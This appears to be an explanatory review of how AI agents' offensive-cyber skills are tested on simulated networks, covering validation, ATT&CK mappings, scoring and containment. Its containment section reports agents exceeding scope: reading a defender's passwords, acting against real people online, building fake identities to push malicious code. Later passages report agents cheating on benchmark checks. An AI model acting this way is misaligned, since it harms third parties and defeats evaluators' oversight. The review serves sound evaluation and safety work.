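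The third step was essential. Of 200 candidates examined more closely, 190 passed checks that the machines and services were running properly. The agent completed the attack on only 89 of those at the first attempt, and on another 31 after the system diagnosed what had gone wrong and let it retry. If Jiang and colleagues had checked only the machines and services, they would have accepted 70 ranges with no demonstrated solution. A model that failed on one of those would have lost marks for a task that might have been impossible. The dry run provides the same check in a staffed exercise.

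This validation also limits what the ranges can test, because each one had to be solvable by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the model that carried out the attacks, when it was given instructions. A stronger model, Kimi K3, retried 150 of the rejected candidates and completed 12. Some of the rejected ranges were therefore sound, and they may be the kind of hard task most useful for testing stronger models.

Ghanem also worried that automatic generation tends to lose the connected story of a hand-built range, where, for example, a document on one machine reveals how another part of the network is laid out. Jiang and colleagues connect their machines through the access that each attack provides, which makes the route workable but only partly answers Ghanem's objection.

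They also ran each model once per range and information level. The average over more than a thousand ranges is fairly stable, but single runs do not show how much a model's result would vary on any one range.

### Containment

Trainee ranges have always needed some isolation from working networks, but their operators could also rely on participants to understand where the exercise ended. A trainee knows that attacking strangers on the internet is not part of the course and could lead to prosecution. A tester can't count on an AI agent to respect that boundary, and may have dozens of agents running with nobody watching.

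Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues saw this on a small scale. When their attacking agents could not get into the intended targets, they turned to the platform that hosted the range and to the defender's machine. One agent read the defending agent's instructions, which contained administrator passwords and were stored on a computer that both agents used. The researchers then told the agents what was out of scope and put attacker and defender on separate machines. Separation is the stronger safeguard because it does not depend on the agent following instructions.

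AISI had a much more serious incident in July 2026, while it was comparing a new range with an existing one. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it had done 122 runs across seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, targeting real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about a fifth). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

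In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because people were vigilant.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to let them download tools and work as a capable human attacker would, so they had not broken out of their test environment. It had also switched off the developers' misuse filters and had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the task description led the agent to conclude that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. This does not fully explain the behaviour, because some agents went out of bounds even with the instructions they needed. But it suggests that checking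 whether the planned route works matters for safety as well as for fair scoring.

The incident also made the runs less independent. One agent left public messages, accounts and files online, and later agents found and used them. Resetting the range would not have removed them, because they were outside the range.

The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers on 28 July. Staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI then announced several changes:

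- Its ranges would get fine-grained controls on network traffic, and staff would have to justify internet access instead of granting it by default.
- New monitoring would follow each test as it ran and could flag or block actions outside its scope.
- Evaluation designers would assume that a capable model might exceed its task, and would limit in advance what it could do.
- Staff would make additional checks that tasks were correctly described and solvable by the intended route.

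In October, AISI (2026) went further, saying that test environments must prevent models from causing harm whether or not the models behave as expected. A companion study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), supports this. It repeated the test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Clearer instructions alone would therefore be a poor safeguard.

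Containment has failed in other ways. Anthropic reported four incidents in tests from one evaluation partner, in which Claude was told it had no internet access but a configuration mistake had connected it. OpenAI reported an incident in which models exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure to gain internet access and reached other organisations' systems. AISI had deliberately given its agents the connection they used, so stronger isolation of the test environment would have helped OpenAI more than AISI.

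Cutting off the internet completely would prevent much of this and stop agents from looking up solutions. But real attackers can download tools and read documentation, so a model without internet access may appear less capable than it is. A tester can reduce this problem by installing common tools beforehand, as Liu and colleagues did, or by allowing connections only to approved software sources.

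### What a test loses without people

Removing people makes a range easier to reset, repeat and grade, but it also removes any defenders who would respond to the attack and any record of how long the attack takes people.

Public capture-the-flag competitions provide free data on how long people take to solve a puzzle, because hundreds of people may attempt the same one. A new private range has no such record. AISI had people attempt its custom capture-the-flag tasks to get these times, but doing the same for a range that takes days to complete would presumably cost much more. Without human times, a result such as seven machines out of ten is hard to interpret, because an expert might need anywhere from an afternoon to a month to get that far.

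RAND could compare a coding agent with people because it had already tested people on the same tasks. Those participants had eight hours and the help of AI chatbots from August 2025, but almost never solved the harder tasks. Sperisen and colleagues then gave the tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each task in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, and a person intervened only when processes hung. The models were newer than the chatbots and could also run commands themselves, so the study does not show how much each difference contributed to the improvement.

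Sperisen and colleagues conclude that capture-the-flag tasks may be close to saturation, where models solve nearly all of them and scores no longer differ meaningfully. They expect ranges of passive, vulnerable machines to saturate next, and argue that tests now need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. Their experiment had no defenders, so it supports the claim about capture-the-flag tasks better than the claim that tests need defenders. They also acknowledge that defended tests would be much more expensive and complex, and that the results would depend on the defenders' skill.

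Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested the idea with AI defenders on two networks from MHBench, an open-source range platform, and two exercises from CYBER RANGES. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own computers.

| Network | Defence | What the attacker captured |
|---|---|---|
| MHBench, 6 machines | None | 6 of 6 flags |
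| | One agent protecting one machine | 4 of 6 |
| | One agent on every machine, or one agent controlling them all | 0 of 6 |
| MHBench, 30 machines | None | 20 of 30 flags |
| | One agent protecting one machine | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| | One agent on every machine, or one agent controlling them all | 0 of 30 |
| Company exercise | None | 11 of 13 machines in 4 h 11 min |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 of 13 in 12 h 9 min |
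| | alias2-mini | 11 of 13 in 4 h 45 min |
| Military exercise | None | 16 machines in about 48 hours, over five sessions |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 15 in 6 h 53 min |
| | alias2-mini | 0 of 15 in 4 h 39 min |

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* reports in its summary that defenders reduced the attacker's success to between 0 and 55 per cent, but these figures leave out the weaker defences. Protecting a single machine made little difference on the larger MHBench network, and alias2-mini did not reduce the number of machines lost in the company exercise.

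The perfect defences on the larger MHBench network are also less impressive than they look, because the defending agents changed the firewall settings so drastically that every server became unreachable. This blocked the attacker, but it would also have blocked customers and employees. If the experiment had scored service availability, as trainee exercises often do, the defenders would have done badly.

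The results from CYBER RANGES need even more caution, because each defended figure comes from one run. In the company exercise, the undefended figure of 11 machines comes from the attacker's better session of two. In the other session, crashing workstations held the attacker back and it reached only six, the same number as when Claude Opus 4.6 was defending. The attack took almost three times as long against the defender, which is a clearer sign that the defence worked. The defender changed the network's passwords, but the monitoring system recorded the new ones in its logs, and the attacker eventually found them there.

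In the military exercise, the attacker had about 48 hours without a defender and less than seven with one. It captured three machines in its first undefended session, which lasted 4 hours 10 minutes, and that count is a fairer comparison with the defended runs than the total of 16. Claude Opus 4.6 detected the attacker after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later, so its defence had an effect. Alias2-mini never noticed the attack. Strong passwords and other protections already in the exercise kept the intruder out, so the score of zero doesn't measure how well the model defended.

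More runs, equal time limits and a penalty for breaking services could reduce these problems. It is less clear how to compare attackers over several years. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that defended ranges will stay challenging because attackers and defenders both benefit from better models. But if both improve at the same rate, the attacker's score could stay at 50 per cent while its ability to harm an ordinary, poorly defended company keeps growing. To detect that growth, a tester would have to keep an old defender unchanged and run each new attacker against it, alongside any test against the latest defender.

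## Mapping stages to MITRE ATT&amp;CK: how SecCodePLT did it and what it found

A range that resets and grades itself still needs a list of things to grade. A tester could make up names for them, but names from ATT&CK have the advantage that other people can look them up. Turning a simulated network into a list of scored stages takes four steps:

1. List what the network lets an attacker do. A tester can't score movement between machines on a network that has only one.
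2. Match each action to a tactic (the attacker's goal) and, if the test needs more detail, to a technique (the method). Some techniques serve several goals. ATT&CK lists the use of stolen accounts under both initial access and persistence, among others, so the tester has to decide what a stolen password is for in this particular attack.
3. Merge stages that the network can't separate. If an intruder reads a customer database over a remote connection, the data leave the network as soon as they appear on the intruder's screen. Collecting the data and getting them out are then a single stage.
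4. Choose an outcome for each stage that software can observe, such as a file reaching the attacker's server.

Because ATT&CK's tactics have no fixed order, the order of the stages has to come from the layout of the network. If a database accepts connections from only two machines, an intruder has to control one of them before reading any data. If the database accepted connections from anywhere, an intruder who already had the password could skip that stage, although the ATT&CK labels would be the same.

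Ferraz, Sonaglio and colleagues (2025), in *The Procedural Semantics Gap in ATT&CK-in-STIX*, ran into this problem when trying to compare real attack campaigns recorded in the catalogue. They assigned each technique to the earliest tactic it appears under, then sorted the techniques from reconnaissance to impact. They warn that this ordering only organises the data and does not show what the attackers did first.

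A tester can also start with ATT&CK's tactics and select subtasks to match. *From Capabilities to Performance* (2025), a study of language models in penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), took this approach. It makes it easier to cover many tactics, but separately chosen subtasks don't necessarily form an attack, because success in one may not give the attacker anything the next one requires.

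### SecCodePLT's simulated company

SecCodePLT started from a network. *SECCODEPLT* (Yang, Nie and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version. The revision lists Nie first and spells the name with one fewer "c", but it covers the same project, and its appendix describes the test more fully.

The network imitates an online shop and consists of five rented cloud servers:

- the attacker's own machine
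- a web server that the attacker can reach from outside
- an employee's Windows computer
- an internal server that stores the login for the database
- the database, which holds the customer data (in the published set-up, a table with one name in it).

An attacker can reach the data by two routes. The first begins at the web server, which runs software with a well-known weakness from 2021. The web server stores the database login, so an attacker who takes over the server can connect directly to the database. The second route begins with a phishing email that tricks the employee into running malware. From the employee's computer, the attacker moves to the internal server, finds the login there and connects to the database. The database accepts this login only from the web server and the internal server, so the attacker has to control one of them first.

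Nie and colleagues score five categories. They describe the checks in a summary table and, in more detail, where they explain the two routes, but the two descriptions don't match.

| Category | What the model has to do | What counts in the summary table | What counts in the detailed description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Find the web server's weakness | Naming the entry point that an attacker could exploit | No separate check |
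| Initial access | Take over the web server | Running a harmless command there | The same |
| Command and control, with execution | Get malware running on the employee's computer | Reaching the internal server | Running a harmless command on the employee's computer |
| Discovery | Find the database and get access to it | Connecting to the database | On the phishing route, running a harmless command on the internal server |
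| Collection | Retrieve the customer data | Displaying the data | The same |

This matters most for command and control. A model that took over the employee's computer and then got stuck would pass under the detailed description but fail under the summary table. Reaching the internal server counts as discovery in the detailed description and as command and control in the table. Nie and colleagues refer to the table when they explain the scoring, so they probably used its checks to produce their results.

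In the text around the table, SecCodePLT divides the attack differently again. It reports that the network supports seven ATT&CK categories, some of them merged, and groups these into four stages: initial access, persistence and discovery, launching the attack, and exfiltration. The table has no row for persistence, which means keeping access after a restart or a password change, and none of the checks tests it. Exfiltration has no row either, but merging it with another category makes sense, because data that the model can display have already left the shop's network.

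The five categories also don't form a single route. An attack through the web server involves reconnaissance, initial access, discovery and collection, but not the employee's computer. The phishing route involves command and control, discovery and collection, but doesn't need the web server. An attacker could use one route to steal the data without going through all five categories. Nie and colleagues do not explain how they joined the two routes in their end-to-end runs, so "five out of five" is better understood as completing a list of exercises than as completing one attack.

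### What the models achieved

In each trial, the model received a goal and an empty command line, and had up to 40 rounds of commands and output to reach it. The published instruction for initial access includes the web server's address, the software's name and version, and a statement that the server is vulnerable. That trial therefore mostly tests whether a model can exploit a known weakness, and much less whether it can find one.

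Nie and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, each model attempted every category 50 times, separately from the other categories. In the second, each model started with the first category and moved on to the next only if it passed. No model completed the attack in any of its 500 runs.

| Model | Average number of categories passed, out of five | Complete attacks in 500 runs |
|---|---|---|
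| GPT-4o | 0.68 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.60 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.10 | 0 |

SecCodePLT had also planned to test Mixtral 8x22B and CodeLlama 34B, but dropped both because the models could not follow the instructions, especially in the more complex categories. It kept Llama, which had the same trouble, because it was the best of the three open models.

These averages are very low. Any run in which a model passes something counts for at least one category, so GPT-4o's average of 0.68 means it passed nothing in at least 32 per cent of its runs. The figure is at least 40 per cent for Claude and at least 90 per cent for Llama.

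GPT-4o and Claude have similar averages, but Claude refused far more often in two categories. In the separate trials, it refused 94 per cent of the requests for initial access and 90 per cent of those for command and control, while GPT-4o refused 8 and 10 per cent (four and five trials out of 50). The two models succeeded about equally often in the other three categories. If Claude refused at the same rate in the end-to-end runs, it could rarely have got past initial access, and nearly all of its 0.60 must have come from reconnaissance. Its average would then show very little about how well it could have carried out the later stages.

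The refusal rates are also approximate. Nie and colleagues detected refusals by searching replies for certain keywords, so a model that declined in unusual words would have counted as failing. In the two most sensitive categories, they tried several wordings of the request and got different results. The 94 per cent rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet therefore applies to one prompt.

The first version of the paper was more alarming. In its introduction, Yang and colleagues wrote that some widely used models could generate end-to-end attacks that attackers could use immediately. But in the results section, they reported that only GPT-4o had completed full attacks, with a low success rate. They didn't give the rate or the number of attempts.

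Both versions could be accurate about their own experiments. If a model fails all of 500 independent runs, its true success rate is probably below about 0.6 per cent (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval), but need not be zero. GPT-4o might have succeeded once or twice in the first set of runs by luck, or the researchers may have changed the test between the two sets. A success rate this low is still poor support for the claim that attackers could use the models immediately. The later figures deserve more weight because they come with a stated number of runs.

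*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless repeats the older claim, listing among its main findings that GPT-4o generates end-to-end attacks with low success rates. Three of the review's six authors also worked on SecCodePLT.

The models in SecCodePLT date from 2024 and are much older than the coding agent that Sperisen and colleagues tested. Its results are still useful as an early baseline and as an example of how to build such a test, but they are not evidence of what current models can do.

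### Two other mappings

MITRE has its own framework for testing models, *OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025). It aims to measure how much a model would help in realistic attacks, instead of relying on all-or-nothing tests such as capture-the-flag. Kouremetis also co-wrote the 2022 paper on Caldera.

*What Lies Beneath the Surface* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2024), a set of slides for the Black Hat security conference, had already required each test case to provide information about an offensive capability and a distinct use case. Including the use case is sensible because an ATT&CK label does not cover it. A model that answers a criminal's questions about stealing passwords and a model that steals them itself could both be labeled "credential access", although the second is a very different threat.

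OCCULT's first three tests differ in how much the model has to do.

| Test | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Threat Actor Competency Test for LLMs (TACTL) | Answers multiple-choice questions about offensive operations |
| BloodHound Equivalency | Analyses invented data about a Windows network's accounts and permissions |
| CyberLayer | Acts as an attacker in a simulated network |

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, was the first model to answer over 90 per cent of the TACTL questions correctly. Kouremetis and colleagues found that Llama and Mixtral models did much better in CyberLayer than earlier models.

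Testers can cover much of ATT&CK with multiple-choice questions, because writing a question about a technique takes far less work than building a network on which a model can use it. But a right answer shows only that the model knows about the technique. CyberLayer is closer to a range, though Missotten, Rimmer and colleagues point out in *On the Potential of LLMs for Offensive Security* that it leaves out the low-level behaviour of real computers and restricts the model to predefined actions. CyberLayer can therefore test whether a model chooses sensible moves, but not whether it could carry them out on a real machine.

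In *CritBench*, Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer (2026) found a gap between knowledge and action in a different setting. They tested models on simulated equipment from electrical substations, where a power grid changes voltage and switches lines on and off. The models handled technical vocabulary well and read configuration files reliably, but did much worse when they had to change the settings of a running device.

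Keppler and colleagues used ATT&CK for Industrial Control Systems, a separate catalogue of attacks on equipment that controls physical processes. An attacker in SecCodePLT steals data, whereas one targeting a substation may want to open a circuit breaker or disable the overcurrent protection. The industrial catalogue includes techniques for this, such as Manipulation of Control and Loss of Protection.

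CritBench has 81 tasks: 30 use configuration files, 30 use recorded network traffic and 21 involve a live simulated device. Keppler and colleagues mapped the tasks to eight techniques under four tactics: discovery, collection, evasion and impact. In the live tasks, the grading software reads the device's state through a separate channel after the agent has finished. An agent that had to open a circuit breaker passes only if the breaker is open, whatever the agent reports. This is a stronger check than SecCodePLT's for reconnaissance, which relies on the model's own output.

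The best model, GPT-5.1, solved 86.4 per cent of the tasks over three runs, and the weakest, GPT-5 nano, solved 43.3 per cent. These figures do not measure progress through an attack, because although some of CritBench's 81 tasks have several steps, the tasks do not form a planned sequence.

### What the labels are good for

ATT&CK labels give testers a shared vocabulary only if they use them in the same way, and so far they often haven't. For example, "command and control" means something different in each of three sources. Barbieri and colleagues follow ATT&CK in their mock ransomware campaign and put phishing under initial access. SecCodePLT puts phishing under command and control, and uses initial access to refer only to the web server. Guo and colleagues use "command and control" for a group that includes stealing credentials and gaining higher privileges on a machine, each of which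 is a separate tactic in ATT&CK.

SecCodePLT's table gives only the names of tactics. Technique numbers would help, because techniques are much narrower. If the table had included the number for phishing, readers could have seen that the third category contains something ATT&CK places elsewhere. But even technique labels can mislead. Keppler and colleagues label one group of tasks Project File Infection, although the agent only inspects the files.

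A mapping is more useful for finding what nobody has tested. Guo and colleagues merged ATT&CK's categories into the seven steps of the cyber kill chain and looked for benchmarks that covered each one. They found the best coverage for exploiting vulnerabilities, which they place in the second step. Reconnaissance had few tests, and most of them asked the model questions and had another model grade the answers. They call coverage from the third step onwards "severely limited", and they list no way to measure persistence and evasion (staying in a network and avoiding detection). They name two projects, including SecCodePLT, that tested some of the later steps by running the attack.

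Missotten and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by mapping six benchmarks to ATT&CK's catalogue for company networks. Coverage was partial and uneven. They recommend more tests of what happens after the first break-in, on the grounds that attackers spend most of their time there, and cite a 2016 study which estimated that attackers spend about 80 per cent of their working time moving between machines. That estimate is old, and the share must vary a lot between attacks, but tests that stop at the first break-in clearly miss much of attackers' work.

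Both reviews are out of date. For example, the restarts and security software in Liu and colleagues' ranges test persistence and evasion to some extent. The mapping lets anyone notice this by comparing a new range with the gaps in the reviews.

Coverage counts can also make a test look more thorough than it is. A multiple-choice question about persistence and a range where an agent must survive a restart would fill the same cell in a coverage table. Guo and colleagues partly avoid this by listing the type of measurement next to the coverage.

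The third benefit is that ATT&CK links techniques to measures that can prevent them, so a tester who finds that a model has become good at one technique can look up how defenders might counter it. Many detection programs also use ATT&CK's labels, so a tester can check whether existing alarms would detect the stages that a model passed.

The false alarms in Barbieri and colleagues' experiment show the limits of this link. When the researchers included each of the three harmless lookalikes four times, the share of alarms that were correct fell to 29 per cent. They also tested Claude Opus 4.8 as a defender on the same attack, with the same labels, in three log formats. It caught all five malicious events in two formats but only one in the third, where it needed to read more records than its budget allowed. Defenders can therefore learn from a label what to look for, but not whether they will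 find it in their own logs.

### Difficulty and missing instructions

An ATT&CK label does not indicate how hard a stage is. *CRAKEN* (2025) illustrates this with capture-the-flag tasks sorted by the techniques needed to solve them. The table shows the results for the paper's agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models in SecCodePLT.

| Technique | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation for Client Execution | 36 | 6 |
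| Hijack Execution Flow | 24 | 3 |
| Exploit Public-Facing Application | 17 | 3 |
| Unsecured Credentials | 16 | 5 |
| Command and Scripting Interpreter | 15 | 2 |

In every row, the agent solved some tasks and failed most of the others. Exploit Public-Facing Application is also the natural label for SecCodePLT's initial access stage, where the model attacks a web server. The label would not help predict whether that stage is more like the three tasks the agent solved or the 14 it didn't.

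CritBench provides even clearer evidence, because its tasks changed in difficulty while their labels stayed the same. Keppler and colleagues ran the models with ordinary command-line access, then with tools that handle the substation's communication protocols. The results below are for the tasks on a live device.

| Model | Command line only | With specialised tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 60.1% | 98.1% |
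| Qwen3.5 | 25.5% | 82.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 31.2% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.3% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 39.9% | 57.2% |

Qwen3.5 was the worst of the five models without the tools, behind even GPT-5 nano, but among the better ones with them. A tester who reported only that Qwen3.5 had succeeded at a stage such as Manipulation of Control, without saying whether it had the tools, would leave out most of what determined the result.

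Keppler and colleagues observe that their discovery and collection tasks are mostly easy and their impact and evasion tasks mostly hard. This pattern comes from the tasks they wrote. Different tasks could reverse it, for example in a network where finding the right machine takes days and damaging it takes a minute.

The gaps in ATT&CK's procedure entries also leave many decisions to the tester. For example, an entry may record that an intruder found an unprotected password and used it. To turn this into a test stage, the tester has to decide which machine holds the password, which account it opens, what that account can do, and which other machines will accept the password. Nie and colleagues made all of these decisions themselves when they placed the database login on two servers and restricted where it would work.

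Ferraz and colleagues measured how much is missing from the machine-readable version of ATT&CK. They tabulated which techniques appeared in each recorded campaign and found that only 43.0 per cent appeared in any. They also looked for patterns that recurred across campaigns, which testers could have reused as attack routes, but found none. The entries for attacker groups cover more techniques, but they also leave out the order of the actions, what each action depends on, and what kind of network it requires.

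As a result, one entry fits many different attacks and many different networks. Barbieri and colleagues separate the features that a campaign's description requires, such as a Windows domain, from those it leaves open, such as the network's layout and how recently its owners installed security updates. Two testers could follow the same description, with one building an easy range and the other a hard one, and attach the same ATT&CK labels to both.

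Ferraz and colleagues filled in the missing details for two real campaigns, ShadowRay and Soft Cell, and ran them in Caldera. They report that multi-stage attacks ran reliably only after they had reconstructed and checked the missing steps. Eight ready-made Caldera attack profiles all ran to the end, which fits this explanation, because the people who wrote them had already supplied the details.

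Language models can do part of this work. *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation from MITRE ATT&CK Based Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to turn written attack reports into playbooks of executable actions. About 95 per cent of the actions had a technique number that exists in ATT&CK. But only 74 per cent of the techniques in a playbook also appeared in its source report, and the playbooks included only 52 per cent of the techniques in the reports.

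The researchers noticed that the model sometimes built a missing technique into the action for another, so the playbook had the same effect with one step fewer. The same thing can happen when an agent attacks a range. If the agent finds a password and uses it within a single command, a check for a separate "credential access" event will miss that it found the password. A check on the outcome, such as whether the agent can now log in to the database, would catch it.

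## How progress through the stages is checked and scored

The simplest way to track an agent's progress is to put a flag, a string the agent must find and submit, at every step. But a correct flag shows only that the agent obtained the string, not that it did what the tester wanted to measure.

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) took 40 puzzles from four hacking competitions, and people had already published solutions to many of them. In 2025, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, searched the logs of its own Cybench runs for cheating. It found four attempts in which an agent looked up the answer online, three by OpenAI's GPT-5 and one by its o3. Agents also found a flag in a configuration file that testers had accidentally left accessible. Every model in one part of the analysis tried to guess at least one flag, but none guessed correctly.

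CAISI estimates that at least 0.3 per cent of its Cybench logs contain a solution obtained by cheating. That barely affects an average over 40 puzzles, but on a single range one exposed flag could affect every run.

One remedy is to generate new secrets when the test starts, as *CVE-Bench v2.0* (Zhu, Kellermann and Kang) now does in its test of attacks on web applications. This prevents a model from passing with a memorised or published flag, but not from taking a shortcut inside the range. AISI also has people read transcripts for all the capability evaluations it publishes, to check that cheating has not inflated the results.

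### Checking the range itself

Software can examine the machines instead of asking the agent for a string. CritBench does this after the agent has finished, while CVE-Bench checks the target continuously during the run. Continuous checks can detect effects that don't last. In a range where machines restart, a check at the end could miss a program the agent had running an hour earlier.

State checks fail when there is an easier way to produce the same effect. In one CVE-Bench task, the agent had to use a particular flaw to make a server unresponsive. GPT-4o instead sent the server more data than it could handle, and CAISI found that the attempt passed. Whether it should have passed depends on what the tester wants to know. An attacker who only wants the server offline would be satisfied, but the result doesn't show whether the model can use the flaw.

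Zhu and colleagues fixed two checks that were too loose:

- In three tasks, the agent had to make a web application contact a forbidden server. The check passed if anything contacted that server, so some agents did it themselves. Accepting connections only from the application reduced success rates by up to 10 per cent.
- In nine tasks, the check looked for a certain instruction in the database's log. Agents could pass by putting the instruction in part of a query that the database never ran. Zhu and colleagues now require data from a specific column, and success rates fell by up to 32.5 per cent.

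In both cases, the check confirmed only a sign of the attack, not the attack itself. Jiang and colleagues try to avoid this in RangeFactory by checking which machine or account caused a change, what the change affected, and whether it happened in the right order.

Testers can detect partial access with planted markers. They might put one string in a file that any user can read and another in a file that only administrators can read. An agent that returns the first string has got into the machine, and one that returns the second has much greater control over it. Jiang and colleagues use a planted marker when the weakness lets an attacker read a marker, and design another check when it doesn't.

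An unread marker is weak evidence that an agent failed a stage, because reading the marker takes an extra action. An agent that doesn't know about the markers may take over a machine and never open the file that contains one. If the tester mentions the markers, the agent may search for them instead of pursuing the objective.

When Liu and colleagues have an agent leave its own marker file on a machine, they count it only if the agent reached the machine through the simulated network. An agent that wrote the file through the software hosting the range would have broken out of the exercise, which is a serious finding but not progress along the planned route.

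### Reading the transcript

Some steps leave no trace on any machine, so someone has to read the transcript to score them. When an agent correctly decides that a lead is worthless, for example, the only evidence is what it wrote and did next. In *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025), the researchers sampled 120 vulnerable containers, compared each attack by hand with the known solution, and judged which of 11 milestones the agent had reached.

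*AutoPenBench* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024) used a language model for most of the checking. The researchers gave GPT-4o the log and one milestone at a time, and asked which command, if any, had achieved it. People could then correct its mistakes. This is much faster than checking by hand, but it makes the score depend on a second model. If a tester later replaces that model, scores may change even though the model being tested is the same.

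*Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* notes that a reference solution names tools that were current when its author wrote it. If the agent uses a newer replacement, a judge that matches commands too literally may mark the step as missing. Describing the milestone as an outcome reduces this risk.

Testers also use transcripts to find out when other checks have failed. CAISI used a language model to search for cheating and had people confirm each case of successful cheating it reported. This removed false alarms, but people didn't review what the model failed to flag, so the true number of cases could be higher.

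### The scores

Suppose a tester runs an agent *R* times on a range with *n* stages in a fixed order. Let *R*ₖ be the number of runs that completed the first *k* stages, with *R*₀ = *R*. The common scores are then:

| Score | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end success | *R*ₙ / *R* | Share of runs that reached the final objective |
| Mean stages completed | (*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₙ) / *R* | How far the average run got |
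| Furthest milestone | The largest *k* for which a run reached milestone *k* | How far one run got, whatever it missed on the way |
| Conditional success at stage *k* | *p*ₖ = *R*ₖ / *R*ₖ₋₁ | How often runs that reached the stage completed it |
| Success from a start at stage *k* | *q*ₖ = *S*ₖ / *T*ₖ | How often the agent completes the stage when the tester has done everything before it |

In the last row, *T*ₖ is the number of runs that start at stage *k*, and *S*ₖ is the number of those that complete it. The same formulas work for steps.

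The conditional rates determine the first two scores:

end-to-end success = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

mean stages completed = *p*₁ + *p*₁*p*₂ + … + *p*₁*p*₂…*p*ₙ

These equations hold exactly for any set of results, whether or not the stages are independent, because the intermediate counts cancel, as in (*R*₁ / *R*) × (*R*₂ / *R*₁) = *R*₂ / *R*. The tester assumes independence only when predicting a result from rates measured another way, such as by testing each stage separately.

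### A chain of 32 steps

AISI's range The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company, has 32 steps in nine milestones. In a hypothetical chain of the same length, every step is equally hard and success at one step does not affect the chance of success at the next. "Reliability" here means the agent's chance of getting past a step before the run ends, including any retries.

| Reliability at each step | End-to-end success | Mean steps completed |
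|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3% | 8.7 |
| 0.95 | 19% | 15.3 |
| 0.98 | 52% | 23.3 |

An agent with a 10 per cent chance of failing at each step almost never finishes a long attack. Halving that failure rate makes end-to-end success more than five times as likely, but less than doubles the mean number of steps completed. A report that gives only end-to-end success could therefore make steady improvement look like a sudden jump.

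End-to-end success is also a poor way to compare weak agents. An agent with a reliability of 0.90 would have no successes in ten runs about 70 per cent of the time. An agent with a reliability of 0.80 would almost certainly have none either, and would complete only 4.0 steps on average. The mean number of steps completed would usually rank the two correctly, but it is also noisy, with a standard error of about 2.6 steps over ten runs for the better agent.

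The same arithmetic applies to mistakes in the checks. If each check independently misses 2 per cent of real successes, a perfect agent that completes all 32 steps would pass every check in only 52 per cent of its runs. End-to-end success should therefore be judged by a reliable check of the final objective, not by whether the agent passed every intermediate check.

Real steps are not equally hard, and runs also stop when the token budget runs out. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, therefore plot progress against the number of tokens used. If *s*ᵢ(*t*) is the number of steps that run *i* has completed after *t* tokens, the average share of The Last Ones completed by that point is

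(*s*₁(*t*) + *s*₂(*t*) + … + *s*ᵣ(*t*)) / 32*R*

where *r* = *R* is the last run. If the curve is still rising at the limit, the final score partly reflects the tester's budget. If the curve has been flat for a long time, more tokens would probably not help under the same set-up. AISI reports this average alongside the number of complete attacks, which is sensible because neither can replace the other.

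### Two ways to average 0.68

A mean does not show where the attack broke down. In SecCodePLT, for example, GPT-4o passed an average of 0.68 categories out of five. Two very different agents could get that average in 500 runs:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that complete stage 1 | 340 | 200 |
| Runs that complete stage 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Runs that complete stage 3 | 0 | 40 |
| Runs that complete stage 4 or 5 | 0 | 0 |
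| Conditional success rates | 0.68, then 0 | 0.40, 0.50, 0.40, then 0 |
| Mean stages completed | 0.68 | 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.08 = 0.68 |

Agent A is fairly good at the first stage but never completes the second. Agent B is worse at the first stage but sometimes completes three. Their averages are identical, but B is the greater concern for someone who wants to know whether an intruder could reach the internal network. Publishing the number of runs that completed each stage would show this difference, and readers could still calculate the mean.

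Small counts make the success rates for later stages uncertain. If only 40 of 500 runs complete stage 3, the rate for stage 4 is based on 40 attempts. In a test of ten runs, it might be based on one or two.

### Measuring one, two and three machines in the same run

Jiang and colleagues score progress through RangeFactory's benchmark at three levels. A run gets one-hop success for reaching the hidden objective on the first machine, two-hop success for reaching the first two objectives in order, and end-to-end success for reaching all three. An agent can't skip ahead because the second machine can be reached only through the first, and the third only through the second.

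Measuring the agent's progress through one, two and three machines in the same run ensures that all three distances start with the same machine. If each distance had its own range, the agent might do worse on the longer ranges because they happened to start with harder machines.

The table shows the results when Jiang and colleagues told the models which services and known weaknesses to expect. The two-hop figures for the last three models can be calculated from their average progress, since three times that average equals the sum of the three success rates.

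| Model | One hop | Two hops | Three hops | Second machine, given the first | Third machine, given the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 73.8% | 64.2% | 55.7% | 87% | 87% |
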